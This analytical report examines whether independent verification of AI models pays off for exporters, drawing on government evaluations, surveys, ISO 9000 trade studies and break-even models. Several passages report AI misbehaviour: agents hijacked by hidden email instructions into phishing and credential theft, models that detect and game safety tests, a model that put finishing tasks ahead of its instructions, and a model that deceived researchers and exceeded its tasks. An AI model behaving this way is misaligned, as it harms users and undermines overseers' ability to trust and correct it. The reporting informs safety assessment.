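Governments and companies can find some test results before they buy AI. American and British government bodies have tested leading Chinese models, and so has a group in Beijing. Buyers still have to work out what these tests measure, whether to believe testers whose own country has a stake in the result, and how much a good result is worth to them.

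### Government tests of AI models

In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek's models easy to jailbreak. It also compared three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. Despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap, one American model did work of similar quality for 35% less on average.

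A company that lets AI act on its behalf should probably care most about agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the AI reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' login details.

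CAISI's later results have been more mixed. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. According to DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old, so a buyer who relied on DeepSeek's figures would have underestimated its lag behind American models by about six months. But V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

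To combine the benchmarks into one score, CAISI borrows a method that examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. The single score doesn't show how much the gap varies between benchmarks. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100%, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%.

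In July CAISI (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models but blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American ones. Anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, so this result is more useful to a buyer worried about outside attackers than to a government worried that the buyer will misuse the model.

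Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together that month, but they measured how well it could hack. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. It never ran its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The testers called these results preliminary. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

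Such results help governments understand what criminals could do with a model, but they don't help a bank judge whether Kimi K3 will summarise a loan application correctly. UK AISI has also tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Governments mostly test for the dangers that worry them, so customers learn less about reliability than the number of published evaluations suggests.

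In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published tests that are closer to what a customer needs. The group ran 34 evaluations of a new DeepSeek model working as an agent to see whether it would exceed its instructions or evade oversight, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model behaved better than earlier versions but still had gaps, mainly on long tasks, where it sometimes put finishing the job ahead of following its instructions. In the same month, the security firm Irregular reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

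### Whether to believe a tester that has a side

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". American AI is also foreign to a ministry in Malaysia, which could reasonably wonder whether CAISI was testing DeepSeek or campaigning against it.

Suppose the ministry thinks a Chinese model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that an American agency would report serious faults 90% of the time if the model were unsafe but also 60% of the time if it were safe. A bad report should then raise the ministry's estimate that the model is unsafe from 50% to only 60% (0.9/1.5), while a good report should raise its estimate that the model is safe to 80% (0.4/0.5). Praise from a rival's government is therefore better evidence than its criticism, whereas criticism from the seller's own government is better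 evidence than its praise. By this reasoning, CAISI's findings that V4 Pro was cheap to run and that GLM-5.2 was fairly robust deserve more trust than its harsher verdicts. Fangcun is not part of the Chinese government, but its criticism of a leading Chinese model deserves extra weight for the same reason.

A tester can also reduce suspicion through its methods. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. These steps make it harder to produce a bad result on purpose.

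The private benchmarks are harder to defend to a sceptic. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the 2025 evaluation a "political hit piece" and complains that nobody can reproduce results from secret tests. But if CAISI published the tests, developers could train for them. Hartford also wrongly says that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, when it tested OpenAI's gpt-oss. He makes uncensored models, so he has his own views to defend.

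Models that recognise tests are a problem for every tester. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. Fangcun warned of the same problem with its own tests. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, and bad behaviour may be too, since a model that thinks a scenario is fictional might play along with it.

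Buyers outside the rivalry might trust a testing body that includes their own government. An international network of government AI testers includes Kenya and Singapore, but unlike aviation regulators, its members are still working out how to test well. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work, UK AISI reports.

### What surveys and experiments find

Most of the direct evidence on whether people value safety or certification in AI comes from members of the public, and only some of it involves prices. For *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Labels significantly increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. But labels eased worries about privacy more than worries about how well the AI worked, and a seller of reliable AI would want the reverse.

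de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments in which some participants saw a certification label on an AI system and others did not. The label raised trust and the intention to use the system, and it worked better when it listed the principles that the system met. Unlike Scharowski, they found that the effects held whether the stakes were high or low. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less. This is the reaction to missing proof that the argument for certification needs. However, intending to use something costs nothing. The first experiment had only 128 participants, whom the researchers recruited through social media and direct messages, and most of them lived in Germany.

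Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, estimated how much users would pay for some features of AI services. In June 2026, she surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants, who each chose six times between two imaginary plans, or neither. The plans differed in price, whether people at the company reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou estimated that avoiding human review was worth $11.20 a month to users, meaning that a plan without human review would attract as many users as an otherwise identical plan with human review that cost $11.20 less. This was the highest estimate for any feature, and it rose with the sensitivity of the task.

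So people say they would pay for a company's promise about its conduct. But Zou's plans did not differ in accuracy or safety, and nobody actually paid. Users also can't check a promise that nobody reads their conversations, so the $11.20 depends on them believing the company. Zou works for a company, Profound.

Zou's figures don't fit well with the view that trusted products win. Among users who ranked both assistants, 59% rated Claude as more trustworthy than ChatGPT, yet 58% of all users had ChatGPT as their main assistant and only 7% had Claude. Claude did have the highest share of paying users, at 34%, but ChatGPT was close behind at 32%. Zou concludes that users come to trust Claude through experience, since 76% of its users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of non-users who had heard of it. But part of that gap must exist because people who trust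 an assistant are more likely to start using it.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about handing everyday tasks to AI agents, the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee were 1.52 times as high for each one-unit rise in trust in AI. If half of one group would pay, about 60% of a group one unit higher in trust would. But among people willing to pay something, trust had no significant effect on the amount, which depended on how much money they expected the AI to save them. If companies behave the same way, proof of reliability would bring a seller more customers but not a higher price.

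People value safety more clearly when they think as citizens. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 people chose between proposals for regulating AI. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 12.5 percentage points more often, and the effect ranged from 1 to 22 points across countries. They also slightly disliked proposals that relied on tech firms. But voters can favour strict rules and still buy the cheapest product, because a rule makes everybody pay for safety, while someone who buys a safer product pays the extra cost alone.

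Researchers could get better answers by having people spend real money. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded. A computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much got the tool at that price, so participants had no reason to bid more or less than the tool was worth to them. Someone who expected to succeed 60% of the time should bid 30 cents. If a certificate raised that expectation to 80%, the bid should rise to 40 cents. An experiment like this could therefore measure the value of a certificate directly.

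### What companies reward

Developers who buy AI pay more for better answers when a public score makes the difference visible. *Certified Decisions* (2025), a statistics paper, estimates from OpenRouter data that customers will pay $9.24 more per million tokens for a model rated 100 Elo points higher, with a plausible range of $5.63 to $14.53. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons. These ratings measure quality, not safety.

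Artificial Analysis publishes a visible score for one kind of reliability, but it is hard to find any effect on sales. It asks models factual questions, takes those they fail to answer correctly, and counts how often they gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that they didn't know. In October and November 2026 the results for leading models were far apart:

| Model | Developer | Wrong guesses, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
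|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

Google's models took the lead in spending on OpenRouter at the end of November, but this is weak evidence that customers reward caution, because the figure covers all of Google's models and price and ability would explain the lead just as well. OpenAI, whose model Astra guessed most, had by far the most popular consumer assistant in Zou's survey, although the survey predates Astra. Astra also ranked second on Artificial Analysis's overall index in November. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but a fifteenfold difference in a free, published measure has not visibly hurt OpenAI, which ranked last on it.

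The measure is also easy to misread. If one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, it gives about 18 wrong answers. Another that answers 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest gives five or six. A newspaper checking facts might prefer the second model, while an engineer looking for ideas might prefer the first. Buyers who ignore the score may have found that it doesn't measure what they need.

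Some companies wouldn't use a Chinese model however well it scored. In May 2025 Willison (2025) relayed the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that far more companies than people realize can't use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own machines, because the models are Chinese. The developers don't publish their training data, so nobody can rule out that a model puts security holes into the code it writes. Chinese models have since become very popular with American developers, so this group is probably smaller than Lambert thought or has shrunk. It may still include many of the banks and agencies that Nguyen has in mind.

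The best evidence that companies demand outside proof comes from data security. Under SOC 2, a voluntary standard, independent auditors report on how a company protects its customers' data. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) describe how large customers began to require these reports when choosing suppliers, until the standard became effectively mandatory without any law. They think AI certification could spread the same way. But they also argue that a decade of work on responsible AI has not produced a market that rewards it, and that publishing a system's weaknesses can help competitors and lawyers more than it helps the publisher. They wrote for the Digital Trust Council, which is proposing a certification scheme, so they have a reason to say the current market is failing.

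Investors also tend to value responsible AI but often lack confidence in their ability to assess the risks. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

### The gatekeepers now forming

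The European Union's AI Act is the closest equivalent to a type certificate for AI. It requires a conformity assessment before anyone can sell a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The seller must document how it handled data, accuracy, risk and human oversight, then add the CE mark, which also appears on products such as toys and kettles.

For most of these systems, however, the seller carries out the assessment itself. An outside body is involved mainly when the AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, and for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. A hospital in Brazil that sees the CE mark on a recruitment tool would therefore be relying on the seller's own assessment, which the threat of European fines makes more credible but which no third party has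 checked.

Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Developers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude have had separate duties since August 2025. The proposed delay makes it less likely that European rules will quickly create demand for proof of reliability. A company that planned its sales around the 2026 date would have paid for compliance well before its customers needed it.

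ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the company has a policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibility and reviews its own work. Anthropic was certified in January 2025. A company with a mediocre model could earn the certificate by managing the model's faults properly, and a careless developer with a good compliance department might get it almost as easily as a careful one. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated ten AI governance schemes and gave ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" for assurance but "none" for signalling quality to the market. On signalling, they rated the EU's high-risk regime "partial" and only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer label, "strong". ISO/IEC 42001 could still become a routine condition of tenders, as SOC 2 did, but then most serious bidders would have it.

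Connecticut has a pilot programme in which independent verifiers do the checking instead of the seller. This addresses the main weakness of the EU's self-assessments. But the state has fewer than four million people, so it can't make foreign developers take part by threatening to shut them out of its market. The pilot will matter for exports only if hospitals, insurers or governments elsewhere start asking for the verifiers' reports.

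Insurers could create demand for certification faster than regulators, because they can charge uncertified customers more without waiting for a law. So far, most have moved toward excluding AI risks instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. A few specialists combine certification with insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, wrote a standard for AI agents and offers audits and insurance based on it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a permit that insurers could check, allowing a system to run in a given place for a given use, but it offers no evidence that insurers want one.

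Insurers would also need claims data to know what a certificate was worth. Suppose an insurer covers 100 customers with certified AI, who each have a 1% chance of making a claim in a year, and 100 with uncertified AI, who each have a 2% chance. The insurer expects one claim from the first group and two from the second, but there is about a 39% chance that the certified group will make at least as many claims as the other. To justify a large discount, the insurer would need data from thousands of customers or from many years, and over those years the AI systems would change considerably.

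### The Brussels effect

If one strict market is big enough, its rules can spread without any treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012, because companies often follow EU standards worldwide. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers around the world. The effect requires a market that sellers can't afford to leave, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, and rules that sellers can't escape by moving abroad. Making one version for everyone must also cost less than making a separate version for Europe. Other governments sometimes copy the rules too.

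Aviation has a strong version of this effect, as COMAC's long pursuit of European approval for the C919 shows.

AI meets the last condition only in part. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so European rules on documenting training or testing for severe risks tend to affect every customer. But the AI Act's conformity assessments apply to particular uses, and a company can offer a recruitment tool in Texas that it doesn't offer in France. If a separate European version costs $1 million a year to maintain and applying the European rules everywhere costs $5 million, the company will maintain the separate version.

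The evidence so far is mixed on whether companies and governments are adopting the EU's AI standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models in 2025, which asks the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses, much as the EU does on high-risk ones. But Meta refused to sign the code, and in 2024 it withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because it found the rules unpredictable. The 35 governments that signed the American-led statement on AI in June 2026 also preferred "pro-innovation" regulation.

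Even if the AI Act's high-risk rules spread outside the EU, most buyers there would get the seller's own assessment in a standard European format. That would make competing bids easier to compare and give buyers written claims they could hold the seller to, but a ministry in Indonesia that didn't trust the seller would still need someone else to check those claims.

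## When the cost of verification is recovered

A company that pays outsiders to check its AI system has to earn the money back by winning customers or charging more. AI developers have published almost no evidence on whether they do. But manufacturers have paid for similar checks since the 1980s, and economists have studied what happened to their exports.

### Exports after ISO 9000

The International Organization for Standardization first published ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards, in 1987. An independent auditor checks that a factory or office has written procedures and follows them, but doesn't judge the quality of its products, so a firm that consistently makes mediocre goods can pass. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, takes the same approach. ISO 9000 is therefore a good guide to how ISO/IEC 42001 certification might affect AI exports, but a weaker guide to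 how a thorough audit of a model might affect them.

Potoski and Prakash (2009), in *Information asymmetries as trade barriers*, followed 140 countries from 1994 to 2004. They found that countries exported more as more of their firms earned certificates, and that the increase was largest for developing countries. They attribute this to the information asymmetry between sellers and foreign buyers, which distance, language and culture make worse.

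Clougherty and Grajek (2006), in *The Impact of ISO 9000 Diffusion on Trade and FDI*, studied trade among 52 countries from 1995 to 2002, separating developed countries from developing ones. When a developing country doubled its number of ISO 9000 certificates, its exports to developed countries rose by about 8% by one method and 4.5% by another. Certificates had no effect on the exports of developed countries. Clougherty and Grajek suggest that developing countries have fewer banks, trade associations and government agencies that can vouch for a supplier, so buyers have fewer alternatives to the certificate.

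The same two economists later studied 91 countries that account for about 80% of world trade. In Clougherty and Grajek (2011), *International Standards and International Trade*, they start from the usual model of trade, in which two countries trade more if their economies are large and close together. They then add certificates:

ln X = α ln H + β ln B + γ (ln H × ln B) + other terms

X is exports from one country to another, H is the number of certificates per person in the exporting country, and B is the number per person in the buying country. If H rises by 1%, exports rise by about (α + γ ln B)%. Clougherty and Grajek found a positive γ, which means that a certificate raises exports more when firms in the buying country know the standard too.

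On average, a 10% increase in a country's ISO 9000 certificates raised its exports by about 2%. With 10% more certificates, Australia would export 2.5% more to Britain, where the standard is common, but only 1.6% more to Guatemala, where it is rare.

The two papers disagree about rich countries, which matters for American AI developers. If the earlier one is right, foreign buyers already trust suppliers from countries with strong institutions, and a certificate adds little. The later paper covers more countries and finds gains for almost all of them, but it relies more on comparisons between countries.

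### Whether the certificates caused the gains

Good firms may be more likely to get certificates, and firms that already export may get them because foreign customers insist. Either would make certified firms look more successful even if the certificate did nothing. The World Bank's *The Effects of Adopting International Standards on Firms' Performance* reviews 28 studies, none of them randomised trials. One of the more careful studies found that Californian firms that adopted ISO 9001, the main standard in the family, were already more productive than average.

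Clougherty and Grajek tried to get around this in their later paper by using ISO 14000, a related family of standards for environmental management. A country with plenty of auditors will tend to have many certificates of both kinds. They argue that firms get environmental certificates because of rules at home and not because they export. If so, exports should not influence the part of ISO 9000 adoption that ISO 14000 adoption predicts.

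Clougherty and Grajek's method will overstate the effect of ISO 9000 if environmental certificates also help firms sell abroad, and two studies in the World Bank's review suggest that they do. Spanish food companies with ISO 14001 certificates exported more, and Ecuadorian firms were more likely to start exporting the year after they got one. When Clougherty and Grajek applied their method to changes within each pair of countries over time, the effect of the exporter's own certificates was also no longer statistically significant, although ISO 14000 predicts those changes poorly. The true effect is probably positive but smaller than their average of 2%.

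In the World Bank's review, most findings from studies of individual firms are positive, including all 12 on sales, 13 of the 16 on profit and four of the six on exports. Researchers may have left some disappointing results unpublished. The studies that found no effect on exports include one of Peruvian asparagus growers and one of electronics firms in the United States and Canada.

Clougherty and Grajek report that Terlaak and King found in 2006 that certification helped American facilities grow when buyers had several suppliers to choose from and could not easily tell them apart. Those conditions describe the market for AI systems quite well. But the Spanish food companies sold more without making more money, probably because certification and compliance raised their costs.

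### The break-even condition

Verification pays if the profit it brings in is more than it costs. It can bring in profit from new sales, from a higher price on existing sales, and from avoiding losses such as compensation or a recall. It costs money to set up, then money for each new release, and each release may also reach customers later. In symbols, verification pays in a given year if

mS + P + L > F + n(c + d)

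Here S is the extra sales that the proof wins, and m is the profit margin on them before the cost of verification. P is the extra income from a higher price, and L is the average yearly loss avoided. F is the set-up cost, which the seller pays only in the first year. The seller makes n releases a year, and each costs c to verify and loses d in profit through delay.

Suppose a company sells AI systems to foreign hospitals at a 50% margin, and $200 million of yearly sales could go to it or to a rival. It spends $10 million on documentation, test systems and staff before the first audit. It releases four versions a year, and each one costs $3 million to verify and $1 million in delay. The total for the first year is $26 million, so the company must win $52 million of extra sales to recover it, or 26% of those available. In later years the cost falls to $16 million, and the company needs $32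 million of extra sales.

A modest price rise would help a lot, because it adds to profit without adding to the cost of supplying the system. If the company already sells $80 million a year to these hospitals and can charge them 10% more for a verified system, it earns another $8 million a year. In later years it would need only $16 million of new sales.

Avoided losses are harder to estimate. If verification cut the yearly chance of a $500 million failure from 2% to 1%, it would save $5 million a year on average. But nobody has the failure records to calculate such chances for AI. A company can easily persuade itself that verification pays, or that it doesn't, by choosing a convenient figure for L.

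The condition is much harder to meet for sellers with thin margins. With a 10% margin, the company would have to win $160 million of the $200 million to cover its later costs. Companies that host open-weight models compete on price and may have margins this thin, so they have little reason to pay for verification even if some of their customers would like it.

Nobody has published what a thorough audit of an AI developer costs, so the $3 million is only an illustration. Wilson estimates only $235,000 for a set of safety tests. At that price, the company would need less than $10 million of extra sales a year to cover four releases, and delay would make up four-fifths of the cost.

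### Frequent releases

ISO 9000 is cheap to maintain because the auditor approves a firm's processes, so the firm can change its products without starting again. Clougherty and Grajek cite an estimate of $50,000 to $250,000 for putting the standard in place. A mid-sized manufacturer could recover that from a few hundred thousand dollars of sales.

Verifying each version of an AI model is more like certifying a series of aircraft designs. If the company released models monthly instead of quarterly, its later costs would be $48 million a year, and it would need $96 million of extra sales to cover them. With 25 releases a year, it would have to win all $200 million to break even. Some developers release models very quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,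 and accessed apps*.

The company could save money by having auditors examine only its biggest changes in full. Suppose it makes 12 releases a year. Two get full audits at $4 million each, including the cost of delay, and the other ten get quick checks that cost $500,000 each and cause no delay. The total is $13 million a year, compared with $16 million for four full audits. The danger is that the company will be tempted to class a big change as a small one, as with the 737 MAX.

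If auditors assessed the developer instead of its models, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, the yearly cost would hardly depend on the number of releases. A hospital would then know that the developer tests its models carefully, but would have to trust the developer's own results for the version it buys.

### What a delay costs

Delay matters more in AI than in most industries because models go out of date quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version on OpenRouter loses half its revenue share within about twelve weeks. If a version's sales also halve every twelve weeks, counting from the day it could have launched, a delay of w weeks costs a fraction 1 − 2^(−w/12) of the revenue it would have earned. That is 11% for a two-week delay and 29% for a six-week delay.

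These figures are close to the worst case. Customers may keep buying the company's previous version while they wait. The market was also growing quickly in the period Zhang and colleagues studied, so a version's revenue fell more slowly than its share.

If each version in the example earns $25 million over its life, a delay of about ten days loses $1 million in profit. For a developer that earns $2 billion from each version at the same margin, the same delay would lose about $80 million. The auditor's fee might be no higher than for the smaller company, so small sellers should worry mostly about fees and large ones mostly about delay. The largest developers therefore have good reason to give auditors access to a model during training, much as EASA agrees a testing plan with an aircraft manufacturer years before approval.

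A developer also loses time when a model fails. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. According to Gangwar, in internal tests the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September the company confirmed it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

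OpenAI has not published what this cost, but it probably lost much less in sales than the new model would have earned, because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old. By November, a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available. The company may also have avoided a large loss, since a business has good reason to leave if its AI agent deceives it or uses software without permission.

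The case also shows that d, the cost of delay, should include the risk of failing. If a release has a 10% chance of failing and each failure costs the company $20 million, d rises by an average of $2 million per release. A careless developer's models will fail more often, so strict tests cost it more, which is the condition Spence's theory requires. But this works only if the developer has to act on the results. OpenAI ran these tests itself and could have released the model anyway, and a foreign buyer has no way to know how often other companies release models that fail their tests.

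Anthropic delayed at an earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Releasing the model six weeks late would lose 29% of its revenue in the worst-case estimate. Anthropic may make up some of the time later, and it is too early to see any effect on sales. Unlike a certificate, a postponed training run gives customers nothing they can check, so any commercial benefit would have to come from a better product or from Anthropic's reputation.

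### When a rival also verifies

The $52 million of extra sales has to come from somewhere. If it comes from a rival, the rival will probably respond.

Suppose two similar companies share the $200 million equally and each makes $50 million a year before any verification. If only one verifies, it takes $60 million of sales from the other. Leaving out the set-up cost, the first company's yearly profit would be:

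| First company | Rival does not verify | Rival verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Does not verify | $50 million | $20 million |
| Verifies | $64 million | $34 million |

The first company does better by verifying, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both verify, and each ends up $16 million a year worse off than if neither had. Their customers get better-checked systems at the companies' expense. Both companies would gain by agreeing not to verify, which is one reason to doubt that companies in a market with few sellers will prove their systems reliable without outside pressure.

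Evidence from ISO certificates fits this pattern. Studies in the World Bank's review found that early adopters of ISO 9000 improved their financial performance but later adopters gained less, and that American manufacturers did better if they adopted ISO 14001 before their rivals. Cao and Prakash studied 134 countries from 1993 to 2002 and found that firms adopted ISO 9000 partly because competitors in other exporting countries had. This pressure was stronger outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Some firms were therefore probably paying for certification to keep customers they already had.

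Both companies can still recover the cost if proof brings in buyers who would otherwise have bought nothing, as Akerlof's model suggests it could. In the example, the market would have to grow from $200 million to $264 million a year. Hospitals that are too worried to use AI might provide that growth. Clougherty and Grajek concluded in their later paper that the spread of ISO 9000 increased total world trade, so certification probably did more than move sales from one exporter to another.

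This assumes that buyers reward proof. If they don't, a company that verifies makes $34 million while a rival that doesn't makes $50 million, so the first company would want the government to impose the same cost on everyone. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States and supports a California bill on independent safety assessments. This is weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't expect the market to reward safety by itself, because a company that expected customers to pay for its proof would have less commercial reason to want its rivals to have it too. OpenAI may instead support such rules because it thinks they are needed.

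### One certificate for several markets

Suppose the $200 million market is spread evenly over five countries, and each requires its own certificate at the full price. The company can have the checks done at the same time, so the cost of delay stays the same. Even so, the first year would cost $114 million, and the company would need $228 million of extra sales to recover it, more than the whole market. Each later year would require $128 million of extra sales. If all five countries accepted the same certificate, the company would again need $52 million of extra sales in the first year and $32 million in each later year.

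Real agreements tend to fall between these extremes, as EASA's validation of the C919 does. If the other four countries each repeated a fifth of the first country's work, the company would need about $87 million of extra sales in the first year and $51 million in later years. It might achieve that, but much less easily than under full mutual recognition.

Exporters in other industries already pay for this kind of repetition. The World Bank's *Leveraging Standards for Development Outcomes* describes a Pakistani textile manufacturer that spends about $5,000 a year on each of 15 sustainability standards and labels, or $75,000 in total. Many of them cover similar criteria but require separate audits.

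ISO 9000 avoids much of this because national agencies approve the auditors, and many agencies recognise one another's approvals. *The effects of cooperation in accreditation on international trade* (2018) found that ISO 9000 certificates are a stronger signal to foreign buyers when the agencies cooperate this way. Recognition can therefore raise sales as well as cut costs. The positive γ in Clougherty and Grajek's equation also suggests that a shared standard is worth more than five different ones, because buyers learn what it means.

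AI companies have begun to combine their compliance work. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a single framework that explains how its practices match both California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code for general-purpose models. It also said it will push for compatible international methods for measuring capabilities and managing risk. Using one document for both jurisdictions saves the company some work, but most of the saving would come from each jurisdiction accepting the other's judgement, which neither has agreed to do.

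Mutual recognition also makes verification cheaper for foreign rivals with good products. A government that wants certification to favour its own exporters may therefore be reluctant to agree to mutual recognition, even though it would save those exporters the most money.

### Who is shut out

Large sellers recover a fixed cost more easily because they can spread it over more sales. If proof wins a quarter of the available sales at a 50% margin, a company recovers the example's yearly cost of $16 million only if at least $128 million of sales are available each year. A tool for one small country's courts, or for a language with few speakers, will rarely have a market that size, so its developer would usually have to sell it without proof, however reliable it was.

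Adapted open-weight models have the same problem. Running Wilson's set of tests on each of the 150,000 or so adapted versions of Qwen would cost over $35 billion. Most of these versions are experiments that nobody needs to test, but a small company in Kampala that sells one to clinics would pay as much for the tests as Alibaba would.

Exporters of ordinary goods in poorer countries have faced high verification costs for decades. The World Bank cites a study that put the average fixed cost of meeting foreign technical regulations at about $425,000 per firm in developing countries. The certificate itself is only a small part of such costs. An ISO 14001 certificate costs small German companies about $3,000 in total and Ethiopian ones between $700 and $5,000. Firms also have to change their production, train staff and sometimes send samples abroad for testing. Ethiopia has fewer than 100 auditors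 for ISO standards, while Germany has more than 12,000 for ISO 9001 alone. Slides for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) put the first-year cost of complying with one set of requirements at up to €200,000 for makers of surgical instruments in Pakistan.

Certificates in other countries can also hurt exporters without one. In Clougherty and Grajek's later paper, 21 of the 91 countries exported less on average when their trading partners adopted ISO 9000, and all 21 were developing countries or economies moving away from central planning. If Australia increased its certificates by 10%, British exports to Australia would rise 0.7% while Guatemalan exports would fall 0.2%. These losses are small and not statistically significant. The number of countries affected fell from 28 in 1995 to 10 in 2005 as certificates spread.

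This is compatible with the finding that developing countries gain most from certification. In a poor country, a certificate makes a firm stand out more, and firms that can't afford one lose ground to certified firms and foreign competitors. The World Bank finds that certified firms in poorer countries have the largest sales advantage over uncertified ones, and that small firms there are the least likely to have a certificate. A little-known AI developer may likewise be unable to pay for the audit that would help it most.

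Strict standards sometimes benefit established companies. The World Bank cites cement standards in Nigeria, which limited competition and helped the dominant producer, Dangote. If the largest AI developers help write AI standards, they could set requirements that even a careful and wealthy newcomer would struggle to meet, as Mitsubishi did when it tried to certify the SpaceJet.

Governments can pay part of the cost. China, South Korea, Singapore and several richer countries have used vouchers, grants or cheap loans to help firms get certificates. The $50 million to $100 million a year that Nguyen wants Congress to spend on independent evaluation would cover the yearly costs of only three to six companies like the one in the example. The money would cover many more companies if it paid for tests that developers could share, because each additional company would then add little to the cost.
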